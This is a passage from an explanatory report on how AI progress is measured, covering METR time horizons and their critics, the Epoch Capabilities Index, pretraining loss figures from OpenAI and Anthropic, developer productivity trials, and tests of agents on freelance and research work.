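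Neither rate is guaranteed to last. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January update, also put recent growth at about tenfold a year, but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the speed to companies' rapidly increasing use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. Once this training takes a sizable share of a company's computing power, the company has less room to increase it. The November figure does not show that slowdown yet.

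### Why the task sets do not join up

It is tempting to put the one hour of March 2025 and the 27 hours of November 2026 on one line. This would give 4.8 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. But the two numbers come from different tasks, and changing the tasks changes the horizon of a model that has not itself changed. The January update shows by how much:

| Model | 50% horizon on the original tasks | 50% horizon on the January 2026 tasks |
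|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours |

On the January tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon 1.5 times as long as GPT-5's. Comparing its new figure with GPT-5's old one would give 2.3 times. The revision also changed the trend, because it lowered the older models' horizons and raised the newer ones'. METR thinks the added tasks were probably slightly different in kind, so the new trend describes a slightly different quantity. METR had also changed the software that runs the tests, which had a smaller effect.

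A growth rate is therefore trustworthy only if the older and newer models did the same tasks, and even then it applies only to that kind of task. For the November report, METR also set tasks that require judgment, which are much harder to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

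AI models are improving at this work too. METR rated the best test designs, which came from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar". Models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". But nobody can calculate a doubling time from two verbal ratings, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, who wrote AI as Normal Technology with Narayanan, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

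### How precise the numbers are

The longest horizons depend on very few tasks. Of the 228 tasks in the January version, 31 would take a person an estimated eight hours or more, and METR had actual human times for only five of those. None was longer than 30 hours.

Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is so high because the model had nearly solved the task set. To estimate the horizon, which is the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. If a model passed every task in a set that stops at 30 hours, the results would be the same whether its horizon was 50 hours or 500.

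The choice of curve also affects the estimates. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the fitted logistic curve. To test the effect, Barry altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, although the altered results were strictly better, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

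Human times are also noisy. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest tasks are probably shorter than their recorded times, since overestimated tasks are more likely to rank among the longest. Correcting for this might reduce the best models' 50% horizons by around 30%, but Barry couldn't rule out no reduction or one as large as 60%.

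These errors affect the growth rate much less. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would also be doubled, and the doubling time would not change. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

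The reanalysis also included people who attempted a task and failed, whom METR leaves out of its averages. Including them raised horizons by 28 to 47%, presumably because the estimated time for a task rises when it is no longer based only on people who completed it. Barry's correction has the opposite effect.

Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length would distort the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger testers, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and lead METR to underestimate growth. If METR overestimated the times for the longest tasks, it would overestimate growth.

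### Are the tasks and testers realistic?

Witkin first objects that the tasks are too unlike real work, drawing on METR's own list of differences. A computer scores every task, so the goal has to be unambiguous. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, seldom has to conserve a limited resource, and can usually recover from a mistake. Its surroundings don't change much unless it changes them. METR scored each task of a minute or longer for "messiness" on 16 such factors, and no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

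METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs and that agents do worse on messy ones. It says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. It has also found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do, and that project maintainers would reject about half of the code that passes one popular benchmark. So Witkin is right that the horizon overstates what agents can do in ordinary work. But his 30% figure describes models available by March 2025 and doesn't show how fast performance on messy tasks has improved since.

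Witkin also suspects that models saw some of the answers during training. Most of METR's original tasks came from a collection in which about 34% of tasks have public solutions. He could trace 35 of the task families that METR used, and 21 of those had public tasks or solutions.

Barry later recalculated the horizons without the public tasks, which made up about 15% of the January set. Most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by only 5 to 10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven, almost entirely because the removed tasks included a handful of AI research problems on which it had done well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is also strong on similar problems elsewhere. Memorised answers therefore probably explain little of the overall trend, although a few tasks can change one model's score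 a great deal.

Witkin considers the human testers an even greater weakness. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks. The original study used 286 successful attempts at 97 tasks, or about three per task, which he regards as far too few to represent software engineers. METR replies that the testers are skilled professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. It compares them to new hires or freelance contractors because they start each task without background knowledge, and it does not present their times as those of a typical engineer at work.

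Witkin is also concerned about how the testers were paid. They earned $50 to $100 an hour, so anyone who worked slowly earned more. But they also received a bonus for succeeding, worth half their hourly rate for the average time people spent on the task, and another for being the fastest to succeed, worth the full rate for that average time. If the average is ten hours, a tester who succeeds in 20 hours gets 25 hours' pay. One who finishes first in eight hours gets 23 hours' pay and has 12 hours left for other work. Working slowly is therefore worthwhile only for testers who have nothing else to do or no hope of being the fastest.

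### Is human time a sensible scale?

Marcus and Davis praise the care METR took in building its tasks, but think the chart's vertical axis makes little sense, because how long a task takes a person depends on many things besides difficulty. Counting the words in a passage, for example, takes longer if the passage is longer or in an unfamiliar alphabet. They argue that one could assemble a set of word-counting and question-answering tasks that take people 30 seconds on average, and another set that take 20 minutes, and GPT-4 might get half of each right. Its four-minute horizon would then reflect METR's choice of tasks as much as GPT-4's ability.

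METR's definition of a task deals with part of this. A task has to be a coherent piece of work that can't be trivially split up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems and the programmer has to remember what has already failed. By this definition, counting the words in a passage would not become a long task just because the passage was longer.

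The rest of the objection stands, and METR largely accepts it. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so no single number describes a model's ability in general. Even tasks of equal length within METR's set vary widely in difficulty. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* calculates that ignoring this variation makes 80% horizons about ten times too long. If so, a model with a stated 80% horizon of one hour could complete only six-minute tasks that reliably. The same analysis finds that the correction would push forecast dates back by no more than about a year, because it lowers all the models' horizons together.

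Marcus and Davis also object to extrapolating from software to everything else, particularly since companies have probably generated a lot of extra training data for programming. METR answers that it has looked at other fields and found similar exponential growth from different starting levels. This suggests that AI is progressing at a similar pace in the fields METR examined, but it doesn't show that an AI with a 16-hour horizon can do most of what a person can do in 16 hours.

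In his May 2026 article, Marcus also called a 50% success rate a low standard. An employer usually needs work to be right far more often than that, and he noted plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%, even on tasks that had supposedly become too easy. METR says the 50% and 80% trends are very similar and that it expects the same at higher success rates. It has not measured a 99% horizon. Doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result.

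METR's defence, then, depends much more on how fast the time horizon grows than on how long it is. Agents may succeed only on much shorter tasks in real work, but if those tasks lengthen at the same rate, the gap is a fixed delay. At tenfold growth a year, even a 33-fold gap would be a delay of about 18 months. Naam disputes that the rates match. He calculates that between June and October 2026 the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. If that continues, the delay will lengthen every year, and METR's doubling time will be a poor guide to how quickly AI is becoming useful. Four months at one company is too short a record to settle the question, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also shows rapid improvement over a slightly longer period, with success on research tasks of two to four hours rising from 23% to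 46% between March and October.

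## Composite scores and text prediction as measures of speed

METR has to build harder tasks whenever the old ones become too easy for models, and horizons measured on different task sets do not form a single trend line. Epoch AI deals with the same problem by combining many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). AI companies have long tracked progress another way, by measuring how well a model predicts text rather than by giving it tests. They rarely published the results until November 2026.

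### How the index joins tests together

Besides saturating at the top, a single benchmark can't separate models at the bottom of its scale, where a bad model and a terrible one both score about 0%. It can only compare models that score in between, and models now improve so fast that they soon pass through that range.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, assume that one number can represent each model's ability, much as an Elo rating represents a chess player's strength. Each benchmark has a difficulty on the same scale, and a slope that determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. An S-shaped curve links the three:

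score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 0.1, two imaginary benchmarks would give these scores:

| Model's ability | Easy benchmark (difficulty 120) | Hard benchmark (difficulty 150) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 50% | 5% |
| 135 | 82% | 18% |
| 150 | 95% | 50% |
| 165 | 99% | 82% |

Going from 150 to 165 adds four percentage points on the easy benchmark but 32 on the hard one. Someone looking only at the easy benchmark would think progress had nearly stopped.

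A computer estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores. Not every model has to be run on every benchmark. If the weakest model were run only on the easy benchmark and the strongest only on the hard one, they could still be compared through mid-level models run on both. Ho and colleagues linked about 40 benchmarks and 200 models this way. When a benchmark saturates, Epoch AI can add a harder one and continue the same trend.

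Each extra point on the ECI scale multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor. In the table, 15 points multiply the odds by about 4.5. A straight line on an ECI chart therefore represents compound growth in those odds. Scores can't be compared as percentages because the scale has no natural zero, so GPT-5, at about 150, is not 15% better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at about 130.

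A single score cannot show that a model is brilliant at mathematics but poor at planning. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that companies can optimise models for particular benchmarks, and that few benchmarks reflect the complexity of real work. The scores are imprecise too. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a 90% confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The width of that interval equals about half a year of progress at the recent pace.

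### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether progress had changed speed on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark. It compared eight curves on each measure. The simplest was a straight line, meaning steady progress. Others had a kink or bent gradually upward. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date, as efficiency does in the model by Cunningham and colleagues when the feedback loop sustains itself.

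A flexible curve can nearly always fit past data, so the study judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured the error in its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated both steps. It also selected the models in several ways, because a company that releases models more often can appear to progress faster.

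Progress had clearly sped up on the first three measures. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. In a later update, Epoch AI put the ECI's growth at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

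WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code for each task and have no external tools. Companies have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions, which might explain the result. However, the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change in speed could have gone undetected.

Reasoning models are a plausible cause, but within the same few months companies also began to use much more reinforcement learning and to give models more computing power while they answered. The study can't separate these effects. It also couldn't identify one growth rate, because several upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines. Two lines would mean that progress moved once to a faster but steady pace, whereas an upward bend would mean that it is still speeding up, as would be expected from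 a strengthening feedback loop.

The agreement between the three measures is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other areas.

### How one model changed the slope

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 raised the question of whether progress had sped up again. Anthropic calculates the AECI, its own version of Epoch AI's index. The AECI includes internal benchmarks, so its scores are not interchangeable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic fitted a line to its models' scores and allowed the slope to change at one point, called a breakpoint.

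Growth rose by a factor of 1.9, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). It rose by a factor of 4.3, from 15.7 to 67.4, with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

The two answers differ so much because the new trend looks steeper the closer the breakpoint is to the exceptional model. Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year, and a new model scores 5 points above the trend line. If the breakpoint is a year before the release, the index has gained 20 points in that year. If it is four months before, the index has gained 10 points in four months, or 30 a year. If it is two months before, the rate is 45 a year. The release date also has a large effect over such short periods. If the company had released the same model a month later, the rate would have been 30 a year instead of 45.

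Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI had not published an official score for Mythos Preview, so outsiders had to estimate one. Marcus pointed to a chart by Naam that converted Anthropic's figures to the public scale and included other companies' models. Mythos Preview was not far off trend on that chart. If Anthropic had been behind its rivals, as some analysts thought, Mythos Preview could be a large jump for Anthropic and still only bring it level with the industry's trend.

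The scores of later models suggest that the smaller estimate was closer. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on Anthropic's December 2026 figures by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, lists an AECI of 169.9 for Claude Fable 5 in June and 177.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. That is 30 points a year, nearly twice the old rate. Mowshowitz argues that Mythos Preview could look like a one-off step if only public models are counted, but that Anthropic's unreleased models make a faster trend hard to deny. By 机器之心's figures, those models' scores rose from 175.8 in August to 186.3 in November, or about 42 points a year.

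Ho and colleagues found in simulations that their method could reliably detect a doubling of speed within two to three months. But they simulated a single, clean change of slope, and two months of real data on one company's models produced estimates ranging from 1.9 to 4.3.

### What pretraining loss measures

During pretraining, a model reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text that was not in its training data. The penalty for each token in that text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the loss is the average penalty.

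Suppose a passage begins "The doctor listened to her" and continues "heart and frowned". Two imaginary models might do as follows:

| Actual next word | Model A: probability | Model A: penalty | Model B: probability | Model B: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heart | 50% | 0.69 | 60% | 0.51 |
| and | 90% | 0.11 | 95% | 0.05 |
| frowned | 10% | 2.30 | 20% | 1.61 |
| Average (loss) | | 1.03 | | 0.72 |

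Model B has the lower loss, mainly because it gave the last word a higher probability. Perplexity is the number *e* raised to the power of the loss, which gives 2.8 for model A and 2.1 for model B. A perplexity of 2.8 means that model A's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 2.8 equally likely words. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity because it is the logarithm of perplexity.

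Predicting text well can require much more than grammar. A model that predicts the last line of a proof has to follow the proof to some extent, so researchers treat loss, a measure of prediction error, as a rough measure of general ability. Loss has no maximum score, but it can never fall to zero because some text is unpredictable.

### OpenAI's sudden improvement

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that log-perplexity on code from OpenAI's own codebase was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the models that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

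Small differences in loss per token compound over a passage. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for a model with a loss of 0.76. That model would give a typical 100-token passage about three million times the probability that GPT-4 would.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) presents a line with one breakpoint that METR fitted to the losses of OpenAI's released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The improvement from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the old rate and about one year at the new rate.

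Only a few months of data support the new slope, as with Mythos Preview. But several models contribute to the slope, and METR left out an even better unreleased model that had reached 0.732. 机器之心 reports that METR's range was about 4 to 10 times.

The record could also exaggerate the change. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer makes longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, which would hide some of the progress after GPT-4 and make the earlier slope look too flat. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the whole curve's shape might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

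Even if the acceleration is real, its cause is still in question. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a more mundane version of this explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, much of the steep fall is catching up, and that pace can't last long.

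Anthropic's record gives some support to this explanation. Its models' loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. By November the best released model had reached 0.237 and an unreleased one 0.225. Even the lower figure means a fall of only 0.043 a year since April, so the rate roughly doubled at most. A jump just before April would make the acceleration larger, but the figures don't suggest anything near sevenfold. The two companies measure loss on different data, so this comparison uses the change in each company's rate rather than the losses themselves. If AI's help with research were the main cause of OpenAI's improvement, one would expect a similar change at Anthropic, which also uses AI heavily in its research.

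Pachocki nevertheless thinks AI could bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. He expects unforeseen abilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70. The next models would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months at the new rate, compared with about a year and a half at the old one.

### Kaplan's objections

Pachocki published the record partly to propose that companies agree on perplexity limits that none would cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's figures. He called loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit.

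His main objection is that loss is measured before reinforcement learning begins, so it cannot reflect what that training adds. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the comparison Kaplan made using OpenAI's own models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but was less capable, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates its minimum capability but not its maximum. Pachocki had similarly conceded that reasoning greatly increases what models can do without lowering their perplexity.

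Kaplan also argues that companies could easily game the measure. Under a limit, they would want their loss to look worse than it is. 机器之心 lists several ways to do this, such as changing how the learning rate declines at the end of training or evaluating the model on text in an unfamiliar format. These changes need not make the finished product worse, and customers do not pay for low loss. To lower its ECI score, by contrast, a company would have to sell a worse product or misreport its results. Gaming loss would be a serious problem for a future limit, but it casts little doubt on the figures from 2022 to 2026, since no limit existed then.

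### What the two measures show together

The loss data partly support the claims made in 2024 and 2025 that AI was hitting a wall. Newport's account of a shift from pretraining to post-training seems to have been true of OpenAI, since Mowshowitz observes that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. But overall progress did not stall. The ECI rose faster in those years than before, at least on the subjects its benchmarks cover. In 2026, pretraining began to improve quickly again.

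The loss data does not show that AI is now progressing seven times as fast. 机器之心 notes METR's finding that the ECI has not accelerated to the same extent. OpenAI's models gained 22 AECI points in the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3, while the loss stayed flat. They gained 27 in the 19 months from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, while the loss fell by 0.14. Capability by this measure grew more slowly in the period when pretraining improved more, though that period also includes most of a year before the loss began to fall quickly.

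The index is the better guide to how fast capability is growing, because it covers the finished models that people use. It is evidence of a clear acceleration in 2024, and Anthropic's version suggests a further one in 2026, to about twice the earlier pace or somewhat more. Loss is more useful as an early warning, since a company can measure it before reinforcement learning has turned a better base model into a more capable product. Some of the improvement in pretraining may not show up in test scores yet.

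Neither measure shows much about the speed of progress outside technical work. OpenAI's loss figures come from predicting code, and the acceleration Epoch AI found was mainly in programming and mathematics. A model could improve quickly on both measures without getting much better at running a project or dealing with a difficult client.

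## Trials of AI on real work

Researchers can also test AI on work that somebody wants done. They can time programmers with and without AI, ask the people who run a software project whether they would accept an agent's code, or give an agent a whole freelance job and compare the result with a professional's. These trials come closer than benchmarks to measuring everyday usefulness, but they are slow and expensive. Most involve few people, and better models have often come out by the time the results are published.

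### The 2025 trial: slower while feeling faster

METR ran the best-known of these trials in early 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. The programmers listed real bugs to fix and features to add, for a total of 246 tasks of about two hours each. The researchers then randomly chose, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

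The programmers had to describe each task before the coin flip, and Becker and colleagues measured how long that work took, including any revisions after another developer had reviewed it. Earlier field studies had found gains of 14 to 51%, but they counted outputs such as lines of code or changes submitted. AI can raise those counts without anybody getting more done, because it may write wordier code, or a programmer may split one change into several.

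Tasks took 19% more time when the programmers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts had predicted even larger reductions, with economists predicting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The programmers in the trial knew their projects intimately and worked to high standards, so AI had less to offer them than it would offer a newcomer. Fewer than half had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. They warned that the result did not rule out AI being useful in other settings, or later models speeding up the same programmers. The 19% figure is now out of date as a measure of AI's usefulness, but the trial's finding about perception remains more relevant, because these skilled programmers were, on average,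 wrong even about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

### Why the repeat gave no clean answer

In February 2026, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers returned and 47 new ones joined, and together they contributed more than 800 tasks.

| Programmers | Effect of allowing AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
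| Original 16, early 2025 | 19% more time | 2% more to 39% more |
| 10 returning, from August 2025 | 18% less time | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new, from August 2025 | 4% less time | 15% less to 9% more |

Both of the later intervals include zero. A more basic reason to distrust these figures, according to METR, is that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because the coin flip would have barred them from using it on half their tasks. Among those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One programmer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

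A trial can understate the time AI saves if programmers leave out the tasks it helps with most. For example, if a programmer has ten tasks that each take 20 hours without AI, and AI cuts one of them to two hours but makes no difference to the rest, it saves 18 hours out of 200, or 9%. If the programmer leaves that one task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero. Trials also understate the saving when the people who benefit most don't take part. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound.

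Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably worsened the selection bias. Work also became harder to time, because programmers who run several agents often do something else while they wait. METR believes AI sped programmers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it bases this largely on conversations with them and calls its own data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

### Code that passes the tests

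Finishing sooner helps little if the work is not good enough to use. In March, METR (2026) published a study of the quality of AI-written code, using SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark on which GPT-5 had scored 65%. The benchmark takes its tasks from real open-source projects and counts a solution as correct if it passes the project's automated tests. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

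Maintainers can also be inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by that figure, so a rate of 34% would count as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected code was merely messy or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other code or didn't fix the original problem.

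These agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer would normally revise a change after review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems and does not take the result as a limit on what AI can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers on real projects wrote their tests to check one particular change, so a different, equally good solution may fail. This seems to be rare on SWE-bench Verified. When METR had maintainers review failed solutions to 27 problems, they found only one problem where the tests had rejected valid code.

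The dispute about pace depends more on whether the gap between test scores and usable code is growing. The share of code that maintainers would accept rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. But counting only the best model at each date shrinks the difference to about four points, with a very wide margin of error. The study therefore provides good evidence that test scores overstated how much usable code 2025 models wrote, but hardly any evidence that the overstatement is growing.

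### What technical workers report

Surveys cost less than trials and give much larger estimates of the gains. METR asked 349 programmers, researchers, academics and founders about their work between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable AI made their work to themselves, their team or their managers, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

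A large gain in speed can add little value because AI changes which tasks people take on. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an afternoon, when it would otherwise have taken far longer. But the researcher wouldn't have built the dashboard without AI, and it barely benefits the project.

METR suspects that even the answers about value are too high. Its own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. But the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary for a month to keep their AI tools, which suggests that they believed their answers.

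The threefold speedup reported in the survey means that a task takes 67% less time, compared with 18% less for the returning programmers in METR's second trial and 4% less for the new ones. The survey is slightly more recent and covers more kinds of work, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference. The true gain in early 2026 probably lay somewhere in the wide range between the two results, because people who overestimate AI's help raise the survey's figure and people who refuse to work without AI lower the trial's. Engineers at AI companies may also overestimate the productivity gains they report.

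Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during METR's first trial, in which AI made programmers slower. The two groups did different work, and METR asked respondents about value, not time, so the figures do not strictly contradict each other. But they are another reason not to infer the pace of progress from people's memories.

### Whole freelance projects

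Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to test AI agents working without a human. The agents attempt real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as a human professional's. When the index came out, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

In November 2026, Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gave a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. The success rate 13 months earlier was about 2.5%, so this is a very large rise. It is harder to dismiss than a rise on a programming benchmark, because people pay for this kind of work and the standard is a professional's finished product.

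The same announcement listed scores of about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, two other leading models from the same autumn. Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high, so testing only one of the others would have understated the best AI performance on the index by about half.

The score does not mean that AI can do 41% of freelancers' jobs. A client who doesn't know in advance which four results in ten will be good has to check all ten or pay someone else to. The client of a freelance project has also already decided what to ask for, which is a large part of the work in many jobs. But the index is too strict in counting a result slightly worse than the professional's as a failure, since a freelancer might make it good in an hour.

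### Choosing experiments more efficiently than experts

Kokotajlo and Lifland had little more than opinions to base their estimates of research taste on. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured part of it directly. They gave models eight problems in AI research, such as selecting data for pretraining or making a model resist malicious prompts. The model under test decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Claude Opus 4.8 writes all the code in every run, so being a better programmer doesn't help the model under test.

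Each run has up to 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia chip for AI work, and 120 hours in total. The model receives a score on practice data after each submission, and its final score comes from unseen data. Jaffe and Sherburn also had 24 human experts work on the problems under the same limits. The experts had the same AI programmer but no AI advice on the experiments. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard.

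The main measure is how much chip time a model saves. If the best expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score that a model reaches in 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Multipliers doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

Final scores rose less dramatically. Relative to the experts' scores, they doubled every 14.6 months from 2023 to 2026, with no significant acceleration. A small gain in score can mean a large cut in computing time because progress slows towards the end of a run. Suppose an expert has 95% of their final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model whose score is always about 5% higher will reach the expert's final score in roughly 20 hours, half the computing time, even though its own final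 score is only about 5% better.

For a company short of chips, the saving matters most. Jaffe and Sherburn entered the recent doubling time into the AI Futures Project's model. The model's estimate of the chance that better research taste alone would make progress self-sustaining rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste improves as fast in frontier research as on small, tidy problems.

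They also looked for new ideas in the models' work. An AI labelled 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component that was missing from the existing literature. Nor did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. Prime Intellect, a company that set agents a similar kind of task without internet access, found no fundamentally new methods either. The human experts in TasteVal also invented nothing new. In 72% of cases they combined known methods, and in the rest they tuned or modified them. The problems evidently reward skilful recombination, so they can't show whether humans or AI could invent new methods.

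The experts were still better at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

### Open research questions

Three months earlier, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had reached a much less favorable conclusion. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. The agent had six days, $3,000 of AI usage and additional chip time to write its own paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded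 the results.

Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines. This surprised Kirgis's collaborators, nearly all of whom had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The authors found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own, but the agents dropped those hypotheses after small tests on unsuitable data and settled for weak negative findings. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five.

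The agents could also send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections the authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again with a better design. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

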